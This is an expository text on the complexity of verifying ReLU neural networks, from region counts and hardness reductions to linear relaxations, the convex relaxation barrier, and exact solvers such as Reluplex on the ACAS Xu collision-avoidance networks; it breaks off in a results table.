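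The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex have 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. For a network of this shape, the region bound is 50^30, about 10^51, far below the 2^300 (about 10^90) on-off patterns of 300 ReLUs. Both numbers are upper bounds, and a more careful count lowers the first. Fifty hyperplanes in five dimensions make at most 2,369,936 cells, so the bound for six layers is the sixth power of that number, about 2 × 10^38. A computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would still need more than 10^21 years to solve that many.

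### How many regions networks have in practice

Real networks seem to have far fewer regions. For networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most (TN)^d/d!, where N is the total number of ReLUs and T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The bound holds when N is at least d, and depth affects it only through T. For the whole input space, they estimate N^d/d! regions, about as many as for a single hidden layer with N ReLUs. For the network with 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs, that is about 20 billion.

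Along a straight line through input space, a new region begins wherever some ReLU's input crosses zero. For one ReLU to create many regions, its input has to cross zero many times, which requires gradients that are very large or finely coordinated. Hanin and Rolnick argue that a sensible random initialization produces neither kind, and that gradient descent has trouble learning them.

They also counted regions during training. A network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, trained on handwritten digits, had roughly 96 regions along a line, or one per ReLU, from start to finish. A network of the same shape, trained to memorize random points in a plane, started with about 4,608 regions, as N^d/d! predicts, and the count then rose by only a small constant factor.

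These measurements cover only lines and planes, so the 20 billion for five dimensions is an extrapolation. The theorem also assumes moderate gradients, which training does not guarantee. When there are more inputs than ReLUs, the bound is just 2^N, as it was for a single hidden layer. Froese and colleagues are more cautious than Hanin and Rolnick. They consider it unclear which natural assumptions would keep the regions few and easy to enumerate, and whether networks trained on real data satisfy those assumptions.

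The pole-balancing policy has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, so the estimate N^d/d! gives about 11 million regions. At a millisecond per linear program, enumerating them takes about three hours, and the same enumeration can be used for every observation because the regions don't depend on it. The worst-case count for the same network is about 4.6 × 10^11 regions, which would take almost fifteen years.

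### The price of each extra input

Enumeration is polynomial when d and ℓ are both fixed, but the exponent is (ℓ−1)d, so every extra input dimension makes it much slower. A better algorithm might avoid this growth in the exponent. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) × N^c, where f can be any function, N is now the size of the whole problem and c does not depend on d. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^d × N² steps needs about a billion steps, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30.

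This hope was reasonable because Froese, Grillo and Skutella had shown in 2025 that a related problem, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two inputs to the same output, is fixed-parameter tractable in d. That same year, they and Hertrich asked, as an open problem, whether the same holds for verification. Froese and colleagues have now shown that it does not, under standard assumptions.

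The main assumption is again the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the exponent in the running time of any 3SAT algorithm must grow in proportion to the number of variables n, so even 2^√n steps are too few. It is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, and it also limits algorithms for the clique problem, which is to find k nodes in an n-node graph that are all connected to each other. Trying every group of k nodes takes about n^k steps. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to anything that grows more slowly than k, even if the running time also includes an arbitrary factor that depends only on k.

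Froese and colleagues turn the clique problem into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, however large the graph is. The graph's nodes come in k colours, and the clique must contain one of each. Take three colours and six nodes, and number the nodes 1 and 2 (red), 4 and 8 (blue), and 13 and 21 (green). Each input picks a node of one colour. The network's output f is a sum of six terms, each between 0 and 1:

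- For each colour, one term is 1 when the input equals the number of a node of that colour, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 from every such number.
- For each pair of colours, one term is 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum for some edge, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4 from every such sum.

The node numbers form a Sidon set, in which all pairwise sums are different, so each edge can be identified from its sum. For example, only 2 and 8 add up to 10. If the graph has a triangle with one node of each colour, f reaches 6 when the inputs are that triangle's node numbers. f can exceed 5 only if all six terms are positive, which requires the inputs to be close to the numbers of three nodes that are all connected to each other. So without such a triangle, f is at most 5 for all inputs, including fractional ones.

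Froese and colleagues study positivity, the problem of deciding whether any input makes the output positive. (Here we subtract 5 from f.) They also study maximizing the output. Both problems are special cases of verification, so the lower bounds also apply to verification in general.

To get a radius, we give action A the constant score 5.5 and action B the score f. At the observation (12.5, 12.5, 12.5), the three colour terms are zero, so f is at most 3 and the policy chooses A. If the graph has a triangle, the policy chooses B at the triangle's node numbers, so the ℓ∞ radius is at most 11.5. If the graph has no triangle, the policy never chooses B and the radius is infinite. An algorithm that computed exact radii in fixed-parameter time would therefore find cliques in fixed-parameter time.

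This construction also gives a stronger result on approximation than the clause network, which only ruled out ℓ∞ certificates that are always at least 97 percent of the true radius. Adding ReLU(x₁ − 25,000) to B's score makes the radius finite but above 24,900 when there is no triangle, and leaves it at most 11.5 when there is one. Replacing 25,000 with a larger number can make this gap arbitrarily large, and the same works for any k. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an ℓ∞ certificate within any fixed factor of the true radius for every ReLU network. Froese and colleagues prove the matching statement for the maximum of a network's output, and comparable results for Lipschitz constants.

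Froese and colleagues prove that positivity for ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d, so adding hidden layers makes the problem hard for higher levels of the W-hierarchy. The classes in this hierarchy, W[1], W[2] and so on, presumably lie outside fixed-parameter tractability. Finding a k-clique is W[1]-hard, and each higher level allows one more layer of large "and" or "or" gates in the logic circuit that checks a choice of k items. The proof for deeper networks is simpler than the clique construction because the first hidden layer decodes the inputs into a choice of k variables and later layers evaluate the "and"s and "or"s of a formula.

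The exact radius can still be easy to compute for a policy with few inputs and one hidden layer, because n^d is manageable when d is 2 or 3. Here d is the number of directions in which the observation can change. If only an image's brightness and contrast can change, d is 2, however many pixels the image has. But if every pixel can change independently, d is the number of pixels, even if natural images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Small or sparse weights don't make the computation easier either, since the clique network uses only a few moderate weights per ReLU.

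### Depth with one input, or four neurons

A single input is enough for NP-hardness if the network can be as deep as one likes. Froese and colleagues pack all k choices into the digits of one number. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, the input 407 stands for the variables 4, 0 and 7. The first hidden layer contains steps at 100, 200 and so on up to 900, each built from two ReLUs as

ReLU(2(x − v) + 1) − ReLU(2(x − v)),

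which rises from 0 to 1 between v − ½ and v. At 407, four of the steps are 1 and the rest are 0, so their sum is the first digit, 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and extracts the second digit in the same way. Once all the digits are out, the remaining layers check the formula.

This construction requires an input with k exact digits. A real sensor with 16-bit readings has only 65,536 possible values, few enough to run the network on all of them. Five such sensors have 2^80 possible combinations of readings, which is too many to test.

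Depth and input dimension also amplify each other's effect. Froese and colleagues show, by spreading 100 digits over 10 inputs with 10 digits each, that the exponent has to grow roughly like (ℓ + d)² when both grow together. This rules out an algorithm with running time N^(ℓ+d). Enumeration is therefore essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, up to the constant in the exponent. Whether n^(cd) with c below 1 is achievable remains open. In the example with 50^30, halving the exponent would leave about 3 × 10^25, a large practical improvement that would not contradict the theorem.

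Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four ReLUs. They store a simulated computer's memory in the digits of a few coordinates, and the layers carry out the computer's steps in sequence. They conclude that the cost of certification grows with depth, not width.

Their results also cover a network that feeds its output back in as its next input, which can model a policy together with the system it controls. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can correctly determine for every such network whether the loop ever reaches a forbidden state, so the problem is undecidable. The robust radius concerns only one decision at one observation, so it can still be computed exactly in principle.

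### ReLU, tanh and finite precision

All these constructions need a ReLU or another nonlinear activation. If every neuron computes the identity, the network is a single affine function however many layers it has, and verification is one linear program. Wurm notes that every verification problem studied earlier is solvable in polynomial time for such networks. This holds when only the inputs can vary. If the weights can also vary within small ranges, a layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, and Wurm proves that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem at least as hard as any in NP.

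The table shows how the complexity depends on the activation and the arithmetic. Tanh and the sigmoid are S-shaped curves, and GELU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The constraints define which inputs are allowed and which outputs count as violations.

| Activation and arithmetic | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, exact numbers | linear constraints | polynomial time |
| ReLU, exact numbers | linear constraints | NP-complete |
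| Tanh or sigmoid, exact numbers | linear constraints | not known to be decidable |
| Tanh, sigmoid or GELU | linear constraints, with a tolerance | NP-complete |
| ReLU, fixed finite precision | linear or bit-level constraints | NP-complete |
| ReLU, precision specified separately from the network | bit-level constraints | PSPACE-hard |

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is in NP for any piecewise linear activation, not just the ReLU, because the hint can include which linear piece each neuron is on. This argument doesn't work for smooth activations, which have no linear pieces. Exact questions about tanh and the sigmoid involve the exponential function, and Bournez and colleagues point out that whether any algorithm can settle such questions depends on contested hypotheses.

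A tolerance δ removes this difficulty. The verifier must answer "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within δ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer counts as correct for cases in between. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports an earlier result that verification with this tolerance is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation. Bournez and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete for common smooth activations even when no layer has more than six neurons. Replacing ReLUs with tanh therefore does not make certification easier in the worst case.

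Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verifying a network is no easier in the finite precision that computers use, even though this leaves only finitely many inputs to check. They compare this result to linear programming, which takes polynomial time over real numbers but becomes NP-complete when some variables must be whole numbers.

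The NP-complete case of verification applies to the robust radius even with finite precision, because an ℓ∞ ball around an observation needs only linear inequalities. In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues proved a PSPACE-hardness result for finite-precision networks. (PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most complexity theorists think it is larger than NP.) Some researchers concluded from this result that finite precision makes verification much harder, which Alsmann and colleagues call a misunderstanding. They attribute the increase in difficulty to the constraints in that proof, which refer to individual bits and can describe much more complicated sets than linear inequalities can. Rounding still matters for certificates, since a certificate that is correct for exact numbers can be wrong for the rounded network that runs.

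### Unstable neurons as the effective size

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how long exact verification takes. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs and 10 outputs has 15,910 parameters and at most 2^20 activation patterns, about a million. A policy with 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and 5 actions has only 13,305 parameters, but up to 2^300 patterns. Extra parameters make each linear program larger, which increases the solving time polynomially, while each extra ReLU can double the number of linear programs.

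For a given input and radius, only the unstable neurons add activation patterns to check, and k of them produce at most 2^k patterns. Checking a network with a billion parameters and ten unstable neurons therefore takes at most 1,024 linear programs, although each one is very large.

For the same policy, k can vary between observations. In the two-ReLU policy from the beginning, k is 0 at the observation (0.4, 0) for every r below 0.2, which is the distance from that observation to the edge of its region. At (0, 0), which lies on an edge, k is 2 for every positive r.

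High-dimensional observations make neurons unstable at much smaller radii. If a first-layer ReLU has 784 weights of size 0.05, an ℓ∞ change of size r in the observation can move the ReLU's input by up to 39.2r. If that input is 1 at the original observation, the ReLU becomes unstable at r of about 0.026. With five weights of the same size, it would stay on until r reached 4. An image network can therefore have many unstable neurons even when the allowed changes are so small that a person would barely notice them, while a policy that takes a few sensor readings may have almost none at similar radii.

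2^k is an upper bound, and the actual work may be much less. In a network with one hidden layer and 5 inputs, 30 unstable neurons allow at most 174,437 nonempty patterns, while 2^30 is about a billion. In deeper networks, fixing the state of one ReLU often determines the states of others, and a solver may be able to rule out a whole group of patterns at once.

A solver also usually overestimates k, because the ranges it computes for the ReLUs' inputs are too wide. When it computes a separate range for each neuron, the excess width grows from layer to layer, and the solver splits cases on neurons that no allowed observation can switch. Tighter ranges remove these cases before the search starts, and each neuron they show cannot switch halves the maximum number of cases.

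## Fast lower bounds by linear relaxation, and the gap they leave

A verifier can avoid splitting cases on unstable neurons by replacing each one with a few linear constraints that allow every output the ReLU can produce and some it can't. If no input change within ε alters the decision under these constraints, none alters it in the real network. A failed check is inconclusive because it may come from outputs the real network never produces. Such methods can run in polynomial time, but they certify only a lower bound on the exact radius.

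### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Over this range the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The triangle relaxation, which Rüdiger Ehlers proposed in 2017, permits every output y that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last expression is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. The three inequalities together describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set containing the graph. Because the inequalities are linear, relaxing every unstable ReLU this way turns verification into linear programs, however many unstable neurons there are.

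The error is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). This maximum error is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 and about 0.09 for a range from −0.1 to 1, so the relaxation loses little precision on a neuron that is barely unstable.

In the two-ReLU policy, A's score is 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), B's score is 0, and the exact radius at (0, 0) is ½. If the observation changes by at most ε, both ReLU inputs z₁ and z₂ lie between −2ε and 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Only the upper lines matter here, because both ReLUs lower A's score. Adding them gives

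ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

A's score is therefore at least 1 − 3ε, so the certified radius is 1/3. Bounding each ReLU by a separate range gave only 1/4. The new bound is better because x₂ cancels when the two lines are added, which can't happen with separate ranges because they don't contain x₂.

The remaining loss appears at the corner (ε, ε), where z₁ is 2ε and z₂ is 0. The true ReLU outputs there are 2ε and 0, which sum to 2ε. The triangle also allows the second ReLU to output ε at input 0, because the point (0, ε) lies halfway between the ends of the ReLU's graph, (−2ε, 0) and (2ε, 2ε). This raises the sum to 3ε, although no observation makes the two ReLUs output 2ε and ε together.

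### Passing lines through a deep network

A linear program with thousands of neurons is slow to solve, and a verifier needs many of them. Fast-Lin, the method that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, needs no solver. For each unstable ReLU it keeps the upper line of the triangle and replaces the two lower sides by a single parallel line through the origin:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

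The strip between these lines is larger than the triangle. It even permits negative outputs, which no ReLU has. In return, the whole calculation consists of substituting one linear formula into another:

1. Each ReLU input in the first layer is an affine function w·x + b of the observation. Over all ℓ∞ changes of size at most ε, its range is its value at s, plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
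2. Replace each ReLU's output by z if its range shows that it stays on, by 0 if it stays off, and by the pair of lines if it is unstable.
3. Each input of the next layer is a weighted sum of these outputs. To bound it from above, use the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a bound from below, do the reverse. Substituting the first-layer formulas leaves an affine function of the observation, whose range follows as in step 1.
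4. Continue to the last layer, each time substituting all the way back to the observation.
5. For each rival action, bound the chosen action's score minus the rival's. If every lower bound is positive, ε is a certificate.

Step 5 treats the difference between the two scores as one weighted sum, which gives a tighter bound than computing a separate range for each score. For the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the weights replaces the sum of their absolute values.

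Because the two lines have the same slope, the upper and lower bounds have the same coefficients and differ only in a constant, so one pass computes both. With m layers of n neurons, the substitutions take about m²/2 products of n by n matrices, or on the order of m²n³ steps, regardless of how many neurons are unstable. Bisection then finds the largest ε that the method can certify, recomputing the ranges at every step because they depend on ε. On the two-ReLU policy the result is again 1/3, because the lower lines don't affect it.

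In a deeper network, errors in one layer's bounds also widen the ranges in the next. Suppose the two-ReLU policy had another layer containing a ReLU with input ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1, and let ε = 0.4. The sum of the first two outputs never exceeds 0.8, so the new ReLU is off for every allowed observation. But the relaxation only proves that the sum is at most 1.2, which leaves the new ReLU unstable, with an input of up to 0.2. The relaxation therefore allows it to output 0.2, although its true output is always 0. If a later neuron's input includes that output multiplied by 10, the neuron's range is too wide by 2, and a wider range makes the triangle larger.

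### Fast-Lin in 2018

Weng and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. For each of 100 test images, they picked a wrong label at random and bounded the smallest change that would produce that label. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances and the time Fast-Lin took per image on one processor core.

| Network | Fast-Lin certificate | Exact distance | Attack distance | Attack ÷ certificate | Time |
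|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 | – |
| Digits, 3 layers of 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 | – |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | – | 0.1291 | 4.2 | 0.16 s |
| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | – | 0.1484 | 6.7 | 1.1 s |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | – | 0.1303 | 16 | 2.3 s |
| Photographs, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | – | 0.0235 | 14 | 26 s |
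| Photographs, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | – | 0.0187 | 21 | 37 s |

The exact distances come from Reluplex, which could handle only the two smallest networks. On those networks, the exact distance was 2.5 to 3 times the certified lower bound, and Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Fast-Lin also handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds, far beyond what any exact solver of the time could do.

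The certificates get worse with depth. When a network goes from two to four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certificate falls to about a quarter of its value, while the attack distance hardly changes. The true distance may have fallen too, but on the two small networks the attack distance was only 4 and 19 percent above the exact value, so the relaxation probably accounts for most of the widening gap.

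The crude lower line is not the main culprit. On the network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, a method based on linear programs raised the certificate by 10 percent and took 133 times as long. (A much cheaper bound, which multiplies the layers' norms to get a Lipschitz constant, gave 0.0026 there and 0.00001 for the network with four layers.)

The training method made a much larger difference. Including attacked images in the training set raised the certificate of the digit network with three layers of 1,024 neurons from 0.022 to 0.173. Certificates alone can't show how much of this increase comes from a larger true radius and how much from a network that is easier to bound.

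The later methods CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically identical, improved on the parallel line by using either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z as the lower line, depending on the neuron's range. Their bounds are the basis of the fast verifiers that now run on graphics processors.

### The convex relaxation barrier

All these methods relax one ReLU at a time, and the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. The best bound they can achieve therefore comes from using the full triangle everywhere, with the tightest ranges that earlier triangles allow, and solving every linear program exactly. Salman, Yang and colleagues computed this bound in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) to see whether the gap came from shortcuts such as Fast-Lin's or from the relaxation itself.

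They also proved that another popular approach, Lagrangian duality, has the same limit. Verifiers that use it assign a penalty to violating each of the network's equations, instead of relaxing the equations, and search for the penalties that give the best lower bound. For ReLU networks, that bound equals the best triangle bound.

Computing the best bound takes two linear programs per neuron, one for each end of its range, and each program includes the triangles of all earlier layers. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes to do this for small networks, again for digits and small photographs. Some networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons, some had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and several were convolutional. They trained some normally, some on attacked images, and some with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that optimizes the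 relaxed bound itself.

The next table shows results for the digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some change of size at most ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. The exact solver had an hour per problem and did not always finish, so two of its entries are ranges. The fast bound is Wong and Kolter's, which uses the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin.

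| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the network trained on attacked images, all the extra computing lowered the upper bound by about ten percentage points. The exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.4 percent, so at least 27 percent of the test images can be proved robust, but not by any relaxation of single ReLUs. Weak attacks may explain some of the gap between attacks and certificates, but not the part made up of these images.

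Salman and colleagues also used bisection to find the largest certifiable ε for ten images from each dataset. On digits, the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times this ε for networks trained normally or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for those trained on the relaxed bound. On photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times for all the networks. Ten images is a small sample, but networks with random weights gave similar results.

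This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. A method that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot get past it, even with a faster solver or better-chosen lines. Splitting ReLUs into on and off cases gets past it, but the computation time can grow exponentially. Relaxing several ReLUs jointly can also get past it.

Training the network so that the relaxation is nearly exact on it also narrows the gap, as the last row of the table shows. Even loose bounds can work for this kind of training. Salman and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which training with plain separate ranges, a weaker relaxation than the triangle, produced the best certified accuracy of its time. The third network has tighter bounds but is less accurate on unchanged digits, getting 4.1 percent of them wrong, compared with 2.1 percent for the normally trained network.

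### When no network has exact bounds

Many different networks compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others, but rewriting a network cannot always make the triangle relaxation exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* by Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) shows that the relaxation is not exact for any network that computes max(x, y), the larger of two numbers.

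The obvious network for the maximum of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y runs from −1 to 1, so the relaxation's upper bound on the ReLU is the line (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output. This bound reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), although the true output never exceeds 1 on the square.

Baader and colleagues prove that every other network for this function also fails on some box of inputs. A finite network has finitely many linear regions, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. They show that one can collapse all the layers on that neighbourhood into a linear term plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds. The only such formula that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), whose bounds are too wide.

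With a single input, any piecewise linear function that is convex or monotonic can be written as a network for which the triangle relaxation is exact. Bounding each neuron's range separately can't be exact even for |x|. But policies rarely have a single input, and comparing two scores already involves the maximum, which is a function of two inputs.

### Relaxing several ReLUs together

A multi-neuron relaxation permits only weighted averages of the input and output values that a group of ReLUs can take together. For the two-ReLU policy, this removes the whole error. Every real observation within ε satisfies ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2ε, and a linear inequality that holds for a set of points also holds for their weighted averages. A's score is therefore at least 1 − 2ε, and the certificate is ½, the exact radius.

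This works only if the method uses the joint range of the inputs. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that real observations produce fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2ε. If the verifier uses only the bounds of −2ε and 2ε on each input, it has to allow the full square around that diamond, and the joint relaxation is no better than two separate triangle relaxations.

By the same argument, the relaxation is exact for any network with one hidden layer if the group contains every ReLU. Computing it can't be fast in general. The clause network from the hardness proof has one hidden layer, so a fast way to relax all its ReLUs together would also solve 3SAT quickly. Practical methods therefore use small groups. The first of them, k-ReLU, relaxes up to k unstable neurons together.

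*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that the choice of group matters as much as its size. The network y + ReLU(x − y) has just one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives a bound of 3/2 for every k. Including the layer's other input, y, in the constraints adds the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and the bound becomes exactly 1.

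Multi-neuron methods give tighter bounds in practice, which raised hopes that they might always be exact given enough computing. Mao and colleagues prove that they are not always exact, even when the methods relax every layer as a whole. A small variant of their construction shows how this can affect the radius. A policy observes one number t, and its first hidden layer computes y₁ = ReLU(t + 1) and y₂ = ReLU(t). A's score is |y₁ − 1| + |y₂ − ½|, which a second layer of four ReLUs can compute, and B's score is 0.49. A's score is at least ½ for every t, so the policy always chooses A and the radius is infinite.

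When t varies by at most r around 0, with r below 1, the pair (y₁, y₂) moves along a bent path from (1 − r, 0) through (1, 0) to (1 + r, r). A convex relaxation must also include the midpoint between the two ends, (1, r/2), where A's score would be (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.02 this score is 0.49, equal to B's, so the best relaxation that handles one layer at a time certifies a radius of only 0.02. If B's score were closer to ½, the certified radius would shrink towards zero, while the true radius would remain infinite.

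The second layer's relaxation cannot remove the looseness introduced by the first, because its constraints must hold for every point that the first layer's relaxation permits, including points that no input can produce.

Relaxing both hidden layers jointly would solve this example, but not the general problem. Mao and colleagues show that the error can still be arbitrarily large when a relaxation treats a fixed share of a network's layers together, even 99 percent. They add layers that copy their inputs until no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both critical parts of the network. Only a relaxation of all layers at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. The result also covers the sigmoid and tanh. They have formalized their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

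This theorem applies only to convex relaxations, but it holds however long they run and doesn't assume that P ≠ NP. Froese and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method of any kind can approximate the maximum of a ReLU network's output within any fixed factor.

Mao and colleagues show that any ReLU network can be rewritten, for a given input region, as an equivalent network on which a multi-neuron relaxation of whole layers gives exact bounds. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so that range must already be known. They see more practical promise in combining these relaxations with case splitting. In the worst case, a verifier that relaxes whole layers needs no more cases than one that relaxes single ReLUs, and in one of their examples it needs exponentially fewer, though each case takes longer to bound.

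## Exact solvers on small networks: an aircraft collision-avoidance controller and digit classifiers

An exact verifier can work with a loose relaxation if it splits the problem into cases wherever the bound is inconclusive. The standard method is branch and bound. The verifier starts with all allowed observations and computes a lower bound on the chosen action's score minus a rival's. If the bound is positive, the chosen action outscores the rival everywhere in the set. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two smaller problems, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in both, so it no longer adds relaxation error. The verifier then bounds both problems and keeps splitting any that remain inconclusive. It can stop as soon as it finds an observation at which the rival scores higher. The search always ends, because a case in which every ReLU has a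 fixed state is a linear program.

For example, in the two-ReLU policy, A's score is 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and B's score is 0. The exact radius at (0, 0) is ½, but the triangle relaxation certifies only 1/3. Suppose we ask whether the policy is robust at ε = 0.45, which lies between these two values.

| Case | Largest sum of the two ReLUs, relaxed | A's score is at least | Result |
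|---|---|---|---|
| no ReLU fixed (the root) | 1.35 | −0.35 | unsettled, split on z₁ |
| z₁ off | 0.9 | 0.1 | safe |
| z₁ on | 1.35 | −0.35 | unsettled, split on z₂ |
| z₁ on, z₂ off | 0.9 | 0.1 | safe |
| z₁ on, z₂ on | 0.9 | 0.1 | safe |

The cases form a tree with three leaves (cases that need no further split), and all three are safe, so the radius is at least 0.45. The case with z₁ off settled two activation patterns at once. Switching z₁ on did not improve the bound, because at the observation (0.45, 0.45) the relaxation was already exact for the first ReLU and all the error came from the second.

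*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several exact verifiers with very different origins are versions of this procedure. They differ in how they bound a case, what they split, and which case they take next. Some halve the box of allowed inputs instead of splitting a ReLU. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate for larger networks, so they developed a rule for choosing which ReLUs to split in image networks.

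### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations, though some may lie outside their variables' permitted ranges. At each step it moves one out-of-range variable back into range and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. This may push another variable out of range, which a later step must fix. The algorithm stops when all variables are in range, or when no adjustment can bring an out-of-range variable back, which proves that the system has no solution.

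Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It first uses simplex steps to repair variables that are out of range. Then it picks a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input and changes one of the two to fit the other. If that breaks an equation or pushes a variable out of range, it uses simplex steps again to repair the problem.

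In an example from the paper, Reluplex checks whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can produce an output between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0.

1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so Reluplex raises the first of them to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
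4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 answers the question without a single split.

Repairs can repeat without making progress, so Reluplex splits a ReLU after repairing it five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In the worst case, it still splits every ReLU.

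The solver also avoids splits by tightening ranges, and it can work backwards from the assumption that the decision changes. In the two-ReLU policy at ε = 0.45, B can only catch up if the two ReLU outputs sum to at least 1. Neither can exceed 0.9, so each must be at least 0.1, and both ReLUs must be on. But then their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 0.9. This contradiction settles the query without any of the splits in the table. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split about 10 percent of the ReLUs, all the rest were eliminated.

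When a contradiction appears deep in the tree, Reluplex checks which splits caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the first five, it can undo the last three together instead of exploring their other cases one by one.

Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point numbers because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. The implementation measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots (the simplex steps that rearrange the equations) and rebuilds the equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers. A "safe" answer from this program therefore falls slightly short of a mathematical proof, even though the algorithm is exact.

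### Turn advisories for unmanned aircraft

The networks in the main test come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks, taking up less than 3 megabytes in total, could replace the table.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further quantities determine which of the 45 networks to use. These are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, which has nine. Each network scores five actions, which are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn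 is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The controller chooses the action with the lowest score, but reversing the sign of every score gives the usual rule of choosing the highest. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad advisory at inputs they did not cover. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties, each covering a whole region of inputs, and searched for violations.

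| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 |
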